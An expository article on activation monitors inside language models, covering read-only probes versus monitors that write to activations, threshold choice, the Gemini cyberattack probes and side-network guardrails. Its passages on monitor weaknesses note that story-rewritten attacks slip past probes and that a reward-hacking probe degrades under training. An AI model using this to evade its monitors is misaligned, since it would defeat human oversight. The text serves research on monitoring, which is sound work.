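# Read-only and read-write access for monitors inside a language model

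## What it means for a monitor to read or to write

A monitor inside a language model is a program that inspects the numbers the model computes while it produces text and uses them to make a judgement, such as that a citation is probably invented or that the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Developers build monitors because the numbers may hold information that never reaches the text, and because the model has to compute them anyway, so checking them takes little extra computation. Some monitors only read the numbers. Others also change them, to draw out information that is hard to get at or to test what the model depends on.

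Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested both kinds of monitor on catching invented names, dates and citations in long answers. One was a linear probe, a small classifier that converts a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer of the model into a score. The other combined the same kind of probe with small trained changes to the model's own weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the plain probe reached an AUC of 0.854 and the version with changed weights reached 0.894. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random invented entity above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With each detector set to raise a false alarm on 10% of the genuine entities, the plain probe caught 59% of the invented ones and the other caught 68%.

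The plain probe leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the more accurate detector changes them because it alters the weights that produce the text. A developer therefore has to choose between better detection and an unchanged model. Several intermediate designs are meant to keep some of the extra accuracy without changing the answers.

### What happens inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual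 stream. An activation is the vector the model has computed at one layer for one token. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Since the layers add to the stream, anything placed in it stays until a later layer cancels it, and a change at one layer can still matter thirty layers later. Elhage and colleagues say that the layers themselves "read" from the stream and "write" to it. The layers do this as part of the model's ordinary operation, with or without a monitor, while a monitor reads and writes from outside that operation.

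Tokens exchange information through attention. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token never draws on later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed once the model has computed them. As Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Activated LoRA*, the software can store them in the KV cache and look them up for each new token.

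Causal attention also limits which activations a change can affect. If a monitor alters an activation at the fiftieth token, the activations at tokens 1 to 49 stay the same. Those at the fiftieth token may change at every layer above the alteration, and so may those at every later token, since later tokens attend to the fiftieth token's keys and values. A change made after the last token of an answer cannot affect that answer.

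The trained weight changes in the better detector above were LoRA adapters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. A square W with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 65,500. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter does nothing at first, and subtracting BA later restores W. Switching an adapter off does not undo its earlier effects, because the tokens it helped to produce are still in the text and their keys and values are still in the cache.

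### Reading and writing an activation

A monitor's designer picks a layer and a token, which together specify one activation h. The monitor reads h if it computes a score s = g(h) and the model passes h on to the next layer unchanged. The function g can be any size, from a weighted sum to an entire second language model.

A monitor writes if the model passes on h′ = h + d instead of h, where d is a nonzero vector. In steering, d is a multiple of a fixed vector, the same for every input. With an adapter, d is BAx, which varies with the input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) shows that steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct edits to a weight matrix all amount to adding such a vector to an activation. If the monitor replaces h with an activation h* from another run, then d = h* − h.

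A model with two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see the effect. Let the tokens be "approve" and "reject", and let the logit of "approve" be the first coordinate of the final activation and the logit of "reject" the second. For some prompt the model arrives at

h = (2.0, 1.8).

Softmax turns a gap of 0.2 between two logits into probabilities of 55% and 45%, so the model predicts "approve". A probe that uses the direction v = (−1, 1), which points from "approve" towards "reject", gives a score of v · h = −2.0 + 1.8 = −0.2, slightly on the side of "approve". The model still passes on h = (2.0, 1.8) and predicts "approve" with a probability of 55%.

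To write with the same direction, add 0.2 times v, which gives d = (−0.2, 0.2) and

h′ = (1.8, 2.0).

The probabilities have swapped, and the model now predicts "reject". The steering vector d is only about a tenth as long as h. A LoRA adapter can produce the same d. If the last layer's weight matrix copies its input, and the adapter has the single row A = (0.5, 0) and the single column B = (−0.2, 0.2), then Ah = 1.0 and BAh = (−0.2, 0.2). For the activation (4.0, 1.0), the adapter would add (−0.4, 0.4), while the steering vector would still add (−0.2, 0.2).

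If d = (−0.05, 0.05) instead, the predicted token stays "approve", but its probability drops from 55% to 52.5%, and a system that samples its tokens from these probabilities will sometimes give a different answer. With d = (0.3, 0.3), both logits rise equally, so the probabilities do not change. A write can therefore change the answer, change only the probability of an answer, or have no effect visible outside the model.

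Researchers commonly use the same direction to detect a behaviour and to steer it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) computed directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each as a detector and as a steering vector. They scaled the directions so that adding one unit would move the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average activation with it. The best detector was often not the best steering vector. For deception and high stakes, directions from logistic regression detected better and plain differences between averages steered better, while for sycophancy the reverse was true. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence about what adding the same direction will do.

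A tool's name does not always show whether it writes. *You Only Pass Once* (2026), for instance, uses the word "probe" for a small network that reads the residual stream at five positions in the prompt and adds a vector back. This probe raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on a two-option reasoning test from 51% to 73%, even though the model's own weights stayed frozen. To be read-only, a monitor must leave the activations unchanged as well as the weights.

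### Three questions inside "write access"

People who argue over whether a monitor should have write access may be disagreeing about three separate things: which run the monitor changes, when it makes the change, and what people do with its score.

A claim about a monitor's access needs to specify which run of the model it refers to. The live run is the computation that produces the answer the user receives. A second pass is a separate computation on the same text, whose output the user never sees. A monitor that writes to a second pass but leaves the live run unchanged is read-write for the second pass and read-only for the live run. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, is strictly read-only because it uses only states that the live run has already computed and makes no further pass through the model.

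*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that writes only once the answer is complete. Leaving out a scaling constant, each adapted layer uses the weights W + mBA, where m is 0 for every token of the conversation and becomes 1 at a special token that follows it, so d is zero everywhere while the model is answering. After the special token comes a question about what the model has just done, such as whether a hint from the user changed its answer, and the adapted model replies yes or no. Greenewald and colleagues, who devised this delayed form of LoRA, prove that all internal states before the switch are identical to those of the original model. The monitor therefore works from the original model's KV cache. For convenience, Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt that cache by replaying the exact prompt and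 answer, and the monitor did almost as well as on the live cache, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a monitor off the live system.

A monitor can also affect a model during training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add a penalty to the training objective whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept such as reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). The probe can take its activations from the model in training, from a frozen copy of its starting point, or from a separate model that processes the same text. If it takes them from the model in training, the penalty can make bad answers rarer, and it can also lower the probe's score for a given bad answer. The second effect occurs only if the training signal, the gradient, flows back through the score. When Fel and colleagues allowed that in their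 reward-hacking experiments, cheating went down, but the original probe became a much worse detector, and they had to fit a new linear probe to recover the signal. Such a probe adds no d to the activations when the finished model runs, but it has already helped shape them through training, so "read-only" describes a monitor's relation to a model whose weights are already fixed.

The mildest use of a monitor's score is to log it. If the score is to trigger an action, someone has to choose a threshold, because AUC, as Bajwa and Poesio point out, measures only how a detector orders its cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a second classifier that uses more compute. During a month of shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic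 in which a system normally takes no action, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

A system can also use a monitor's score to stop the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use probes that read the activations at one middle layer and score the user's prompt for signs of a cyberattack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing with the answer. Google has deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

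A score can also trigger a rewrite of the activations or the text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) rewrites activations. It measures each activation along a few directions linked to memorised text and subtracts a correction only where the response is strong enough, so the monitor reads at every token but writes at only a few. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) rewrites text. When its probe detects an error in a chain of reasoning, the system either inserts an instruction to recheck or generates the previous step again. The system never inserts a vector d into the model, but the later activations still differ because the model is working on different text.

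### The read-only guarantee

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model on its own produces the token y after the text x, and p_M(y | x) for the same probability with the monitor attached. The read-only guarantee is that

p_M(y | x) = p(y | x) for every text x and every token y.

The KL divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ, is then zero for every x. If the model passes on every activation unchanged, every later step of the computation starts from the same numbers, so the final logits and the probabilities are also the same. This follows without any test, whatever g is and however well the probe detects anything, but whether real serving software satisfies the equation is a separate question.

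This guarantee is stronger than a good test result because it covers every prompt. Suppose a developer attaches an adapter to the live run, tries a thousand prompts and finds an average KL divergence of 0.005. The adapter could have changed the output slightly on all thousand prompts, or it could have changed nothing on 999 of them and produced a divergence of 5 on the last, which would be a drastically different answer. A read-only monitor rules out such a large change even on prompts that nobody has tried.

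A read-only monitor never changes the model's output, but a monitor that writes may also leave it unchanged. In the two-token example, d = (0.3, 0.3) left the probabilities unchanged even though the monitor had written to the activation. A write that has no visible effect on some inputs may still have one on others.

The guarantee also does not mean that the user will receive the same text. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with answer 1 in 50% of cases, answer 2 in 30% and answer 3 in 20%, and a read-only probe's score passes the threshold only on answer 3. If the system holds back each answer until the check is over, the user gets a refusal in place of answer 3, even though the model computes exactly what it would have computed without the probe, with the same probabilities. When the probe scores only the prompt, as in the work of Kramár and colleagues, a given prompt either always goes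 through or never does.

A monitor that can halt the model has considerable power, but its power is narrower than that of a monitor that can write. A halting probe can block a good answer, and users will notice, but apart from the refusal message it cannot produce an answer that the model would not have produced by itself. A write to the live run can shift the probabilities towards any answer. Rewriting the text is harder to classify. For each text x the model's probabilities are still p(y | x), so the equation holds, but the system has swapped one x for another and the final answer can change a lot. Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA probes to build a system that stops and abstains when a token's score is too high. Its users get text that differs from the original model's both because the adapter changes the wording of the answers and because the threshold withholds some of them.

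## Probes that only read

A linear probe is the simplest monitor that keeps the read-only guarantee. It has one weight for each coordinate of the activation it reads, plus a constant.

### Training a linear probe

The developer starts with a collection of texts and gives each one a label y, which is 1 if the monitor should flag the text and 0 if it should not. For a monitor of cyberattacks, a request for help with breaking into a database gets a 1, and a request to explain a famous old breach gets a 0. The developer then runs the language model on every text and saves the activation h at a chosen layer. From h the probe computes

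p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, b is a single number, and σ maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, so p can estimate the probability that the label is 1.

Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss and leaves the language model's weights fixed. The loss on a text is −log p if its label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if its label is 0. At each training step, a text with label y changes w by a small multiple of (y − p)h. For the activation h = (2.0, 1.8) from the two-token example, with w = (−1, 1) and b = 0, the score is −0.2 and p is 0.45. If the label is 1, the step adds a small multiple of 0.55 × (2.0, 1.8) to w, which raises the score of this text and of any other text whose activation points in a similar direction.

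An activation in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 coordinates, and a training set may hold only a few thousand texts, so w can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. The usual remedy is L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of w. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained linear probes to tell factual answers from invented ones, and the penalty raised the probes' average AUC from 0.928 to 0.952.

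The last step is to choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for every attack. For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2.

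### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

A prompt has one activation per token, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. Averaging the per-token scores works tolerably on short prompts but fails almost completely on long ones. If 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average rises only from −1 to −0.9993, which is too small a change to detect with any sensible threshold.

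An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It computes two numbers for each token, a value v · y and a relevance q · y, where y is the token's activation after a small neural network has processed it, and q and v are vectors learned in training. The probe's score is the average of the values, weighted in proportion to e^(q · y). The weighting helps, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens with small weights can together still outweigh the few tokens of a short attack.

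Using only the highest token score instead gives a harmless prompt of a million tokens a million chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe of this type flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

They tested these designs in January 2026 on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test set included short attacks, conversations that become malicious after several turns, attacks hidden in whole code repositories, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. For comparison, they also asked Gemini models to classify the prompts. The last column gives the overall error, calculated with the same weights used to choose the threshold.

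| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Story attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

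Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short prompts. Training on long prompts gave slightly better results but cost 22 times as much, because the saved activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a classifier. They also built a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

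These are good results for a monitor that reads the model without changing it, except on story attacks, where the selected probe missed more than two in five and Flash missed one in five. Such a probe can't be relied on to catch determined attackers.

Probes can combine layers as well as tokens. The best single layer for Lee and colleagues' hallucination probes was the 14th in a Llama model, the 16th in a Mistral model and the 18th in a Qwen model, and neighbouring layers were nearly as good. Averaging the probes from the five best layers gave an AUC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the best layer. The gain is negligible, but the developer doesn't have to know in advance which layer is best.

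### Buried information

A linear probe can also fail on a single activation that contains all the necessary information. For example, a layer might have two coordinates. The first is 1 if a sentence contains the word "not", and the second is 1 if the sentence would be true without that word.

| Sentence | h | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Spain | (0, 0) | no |
| Paris is in France | (0, 1) | yes |
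| Paris is not in Spain | (1, 0) | yes |
| Paris is not in France | (1, 1) | no |

A sentence is true when exactly one of the coordinates is 1, a relation called exclusive or, or XOR. A linear probe calls a sentence true if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b is above zero. To get all four right it would need

b ≤ 0, w₂ + b > 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two outer ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four sentences right, for instance with w = (1, 1) and b = −0.5. Its AUC is always exactly 0.5, because the scores of the two true sentences have the same sum as the scores of the two false ones for any weights.

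A slightly larger reader solves the problem. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

relu(h₁ + h₂) − 2 relu(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

comes to 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four sentences. So does h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂, which needs only one product. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds monitors out of product terms like this one and evaluates more of them when a case is hard.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that captures the difference. It is defined for a family V of readers, such as all linear probes. H(Y) is the lowest average loss a reader in V can reach when it predicts the label Y without seeing h, and H(Y | h) is the lowest it can reach with h. The usable information is H(Y) − H(Y | h). If the four sentences are equally likely, the best linear probe can do no better than predict p = 0.5 for each, so the usable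 information is zero. For readers with one hidden layer, it is one bit, which is all the information in the label.

Ordinary information theory does not account for the computation needed to extract information. Its data processing inequality means that no function of h can carry more information about Y than h does. An encrypted message and its decryption carry the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but a reader who cannot break the code can use that information only after the message is decrypted.

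The same reasoning applies to writing. If d is a fixed vector or computed from h, anything that can be computed from h′ = h + d can also be computed from h by adding d first. So the write adds no information about h. It may not make the information easier to use either. If an adapter adds d = BAh, a linear probe directly after it is still a linear function of h and still gets at most three sentences right. The adapter can help only once the altered activation passes through later, nonlinear layers, and the benefit then comes from the extra computation. A developer could run that computation on a saved copy of h and leave the live run alone. Patching in an activation from another run does add information, but it is about that other run.

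Buried information differs from a property that the model never computed. Suppose a prompt contains the product of two 500-digit primes. The digits determine both factors, but if the model has not factored the number, a probe would have to factor it to produce them. In the XOR case, the inputs are already available and the probe needs only one more step, whereas here it would have to do nearly all the computation.

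Comparison with an untrained network can help show whether a probe reads information from a network's activations or works it out itself. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used probes to recover the state of the board from its activations. Probes with a hidden layer made far fewer errors than linear probes on the trained network, but only slightly fewer on a network with random weights. If the larger probes had been working out the board from the moves, they should have done much better than the linear ones on the random network too.

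Sometimes h no longer contains the information, and no probe, however large, can recover it. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in the final layer's summary of a text in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A linear probe scored 0.066 and a larger probe only 0.086, whereas a linear probe on a plain list of the words scored 0.359.

### Invented facts and future actions

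Lee and colleagues found almost no information about hallucinations that a linear probe missed. They took questions and dialogues from three datasets, each paired with a factual and an invented reply, ran three models on the text and saved the activation at the last token. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units scored within 0.002 AUC of the regularised linear probe for every combination of model and dataset. None of twelve more elaborate designs outperformed the linear one.

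Most of the signal that separates factual replies from invented ones is the difference between their average activations. Scoring each reply only by its position along the direction of this difference gave an AUC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed that direction from the activations, the AUC fell to 0.499, which is chance level.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is narrow. Their models read replies that the datasets supplied. In a small pilot on answers a Qwen model had written, the direction from the supplied replies gave an AUC of 0.477, which is no better than chance. The directions for different datasets also had little in common. On the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, adapters beat linear probes. It is fair to say that simple probes suffice for supplied answers from a familiar dataset, but that conclusion is a poor guide to what a chatbot will need.

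A simpler method may compete with even a good hallucination probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes with detectors that use the model's confidence in its own output, and the confidence detectors had the higher AUC in every model with more than 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage was that it could flag a likely hallucination before the first word of the answer.

Early warning would be most useful for agents, which can send emails or delete files, but the results here are discouraging. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginnings of unsafe answers and trained probes on the last token. The probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than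 always guessing the more common outcome.

A probe can reach an AUC of 0.8 without detecting anything about the action itself. Suppose a model continues an unsafe answer 80% of the time in one subject area and 20% of the time in another, with equally many prompts from each. A probe that detects only the subject area then has an AUC of exactly 0.80. This example is invented, but the transfer tests are consistent with it. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one area and tested it on another, it brought no improvement in five of six pairings.

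The other experiments failed in different ways. A direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its original version never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. In Gemma-3-27B, two blackmail scenarios that began with the same text produced indistinguishable activations until the texts diverged. This was inevitable because activations depend only on the text so far.

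A hallucination probe judges a reply that already exists, while a pre-action probe has to predict one that does not. Random sampling limits how accurate that prediction can be, however good the probe is. If the model gives a harmful action a probability of 60% and the system then samples at random, even the best possible probe can only estimate that probability, not which action the system will sample. These negative results cover three model families and three methods, so they do not rule out advance warning, but they do show that a probe for future behaviour needs to outperform one that detects only the topic.

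### What activations add to the visible text

A model's activations are computed from the text, so an ideal reader of the text would never need them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states this as a small theorem. Let O be everything the model has seen and A its activations. Since O determines A, the activations contain no information about any outcome Y beyond what O contains, or I(Y; A | O) = 0. For research on models' future choices, *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore argues that any test of activations should include an attempt to make the same prediction from the input.

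Real readers are limited, so activations may still save them a lot of work. Gao tested how much activations help on four tasks, comparing a monitor that used the visible text with one that used both the text and activations. Gao set the thresholds on separate data so that at most 5% of harmless cases should raise an alarm.

| Event to predict | AUC, text | AUC, text and activations | Caught, text | Caught, text and activations |
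|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped on two of the four, high-stakes prompts and refusals. The gain was larger on high-stakes prompts, but the text monitor there used only simple word statistics, and a better one might close the gap. The result on refusals is more convincing because that text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gain remained when Gao kept only the 762 requests that had not appeared in training.

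A probe with a high AUC can still miss every case at a strict threshold. On the planted-instruction task, another probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, ranked individual attempts with an AUC of 0.922, yet at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. A strict threshold is higher than the scores of nearly all harmless attempts, so an attempt in which the agent obeys can outscore most of them and still be missed. If the agent gets several tries per task, the threshold must be higher still to keep the same false-alarm rate per task. With ten independent tries, a 5% false-alarm rate per try becomes 40% per task, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Gao counted ten tries as one case, so the threshold had to allow for the highest harmless score among them.

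The web agent has no results in the last two columns because Gao had only 23 harmless examples. A developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% sure that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the probability that all 59 would fall below the threshold would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for predicting whether a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts. Adding activations to a combination of other signals raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.727 on its own.

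The main argument for probes is that they cost less to run than text monitors. In preliminary tests, the probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* classified unsafe text better than several language models of 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, did slightly better than the selected Gemini probe. A strong text monitor can often match a probe, but few developers will want to pay to run one on every prompt.

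### Decodable and used

Researchers who studied grammar in earlier language models found two reasons why a probe's success doesn't prove that the model represents a property and uses it. The probe may have learned the task by itself, and the model may represent the property without using it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well probes can do by memorising. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to recover the tags. Since the tags follow no rule of language, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was much better at memorising, so its extra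 0.1 points on the real task are almost no evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagreed with the remedy. They argued that, in terms of information, learning the task is the same as reading it off the activations, so one should always use the most accurate probe. They are right about monitors, because the developer wants to catch attacks in new data and it hardly matters whether the model or the probe did the last step. The control is still worth running for a claim about the model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a two-layer probe to recover the colours of objects in six models, and the correct answer was among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. The same kind of probe did as well or better on randomly shuffled labels.

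The other problem is that even a perfect probe can recover information the model may not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information was already in the pretrained word vectors at the input, and the models passed it on.

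The same thing happens in newer systems. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could decode many features of Sudoku puzzles and mazes from a reasoning model. But deleting the probes' directions harmed the model's solutions about as little as deleting random directions. In *Detection Without Correction*, steering along the hallucination probe's direction corrected no wrong answers in any of seven models.

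A model can produce a wrong answer even when the right one is decodable. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer in cases where the model had chosen the wrong candidate, and the probe recovered the right one 73.9% of the time. The paper describes the information as present but not used. That may be so, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Suppose a model's two logits are (5, 1) when the first option is correct and (5, 4) when the second is. The model always picks the first option, even though the information has reached the output and the correct answer can be read from the second logit. It is lost only when the largest logit is picked.

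A probe can still work as an alarm if its signal correlates with the behaviour, but it fails when that correlation breaks, for instance on a new kind of prompt. Showing why the model acted requires an intervention, such as activation patching. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into separate features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. The probe's weights alone were not enough to distinguish the two groups.

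## Extra computation on copied activations

A linear probe does almost no computation, and some information takes more to extract, as the exclusive-or example showed. A developer can do the extra computation on copies of the activations, which keeps the read-only guarantee. The developer can feed the copies to a small network that runs beside the model, run the model onward from them with a question about the text, or insert them into a second language model that describes them in words.

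### Side networks

In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple built side networks of several sizes for four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They call these networks disentangled safety adapters, which is a little misleading because a LoRA adapter changes the model's activations and these networks do not. The most elaborate version uses ladder side-tuning, which Sung and colleagues developed in 2022 to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning.

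The side network is a shrunken version of the model it monitors, with vectors a sixteenth as long. Each of its layers takes in the side network's own previous state g and a copy of the model's activation h at the same depth. For layer l,

g_l = F_l(g_(l−1), h_l).

No h depends on any g, so information flows out of the model and never back in.

A weight matrix with a sixteenth of the rows and columns has 1/256 of the entries, so the side network for a 7-billion-parameter model has only about 25 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, it adds 0.77% to the model's arithmetic on a 500-token text and 0.84% on a 1,000-token text. In code not optimised for speed, the side network made a pass through the model take about 5% longer.

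Summedits, the hardest of the four tests, pairs documents with summaries, some of which contain factual errors. The table shows each monitor's AUC.

| Base model | Small separate model | Linear head | Feed-forward side layers | Side network | Full LoRA guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
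| Gemma2-9B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The linear head is an ordinary probe on one layer. The full LoRA guard is a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned for the task, and has to process the document and summary from the beginning. LoRA changes all the intermediate activations, so the guard can't reuse any from the live run, and it doubles the computation. On the two Qwen models, the side network does as well as the guard with less than 1% extra computation. On Mistral, it closes 0.28 of the 0.30 gap between the linear head and the guard, and on Gemma, 0.19 of the 0.23 gap.

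The small separate model is about the size of the side network but works from the text alone, and it does little better than guessing. The side network's score therefore depends on the copied activations. The extra computation matters too, since on Mistral the linear head also uses copied activations but reaches only 0.62.

It is less clear which part of that computation matters. The feed-forward side layers take in activations from every depth but process each token separately. To find an error in a summary, a monitor has to compare a claim in one place with a sentence in another, which the side network's attention layers can do. But the side network also uses four times as much computation as the feed-forward layers and starts from weights trained to imitate the base model, so the table doesn't show which of these differences matters.

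The gains on the other tests were much smaller. On hate speech, linear heads scored 0.96 to 0.98 and side networks scored 0.98 or 0.99. On unsafe prompts, linear heads scored 0.88 to 0.92 and side networks scored 0.93 or 0.94. Training was unstable on Mistral and Gemma, so Krishna and colleagues ran it three times and kept the run that did best on validation data. A difference of 0.02 in any of these results means little. A developer has no good reason to build a side network to catch hate speech, but probably has one to catch unsupported claims in summaries.

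### Changing only the logits

A side network can also produce logits of its own, which the system mixes with the model's before it picks a token:

probabilities = softmax[λz + (1 − λ)z′].

Here z is the model's logits, z′ is the side network's logits, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier two-token example, the model's logits were (2.0, 1.8) and "reject" had a probability of 45%. If the side network's logits are (1.0, 3.0) and λ is 0.5, the mixture is (1.5, 2.4) and the probability of "reject" rises to 71%.

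This design falls between reading and writing. For any given text, the base model's activations are unchanged, so a probe attached to the model still receives the kind of activations it was trained on. But mixing the logits can change the output probabilities, and when it does, the read-only guarantee fails. Because mixed logits can lead to any answer, this system has as much power over the output as one that edits activations.

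Krishna and colleagues limited that power with a second side network that classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is classified as safe, λ is 1 and the user gets the base model's answer. Otherwise λ is 0 and the first side network writes the answer alone. They tried this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. Its score for harmful answers on the StrongREJECT test fell from 0.58 to 0.04, the same as after ordinary LoRA safety training. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 51.2% to 48.7%, compared with a fall to 46.0% with LoRA.

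Since λ is 1 for every prompt classified as safe, the entire drop in MMLU score must come from harmless questions that the classifier flagged. The safety score may overstate the system's safety, because StrongREJECT gives useless answers a low harm score and this small network writes poorly without the base model's logits. Another version duplicates the model's last two layers and fine-tunes only the duplicates. It kept the original conversation score, with 50.2% on MMLU and a harm score of 0.11, but needs about 6% more computation.

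### Appended questions

The most efficient way to get more computation out of a model is to ask it about the text it has just processed. Suppose a conversation is 2,000 tokens long and the monitor adds a question at tokens 2,001 to 2,040. Because attention is causal, the question doesn't change the activations at tokens 1 to 2,000, so the monitor can start from a copy of the KV cache and discard the copy afterwards. If the monitor added the question to the live cache instead, the question would come before the user's next message and could affect the model's next answer.

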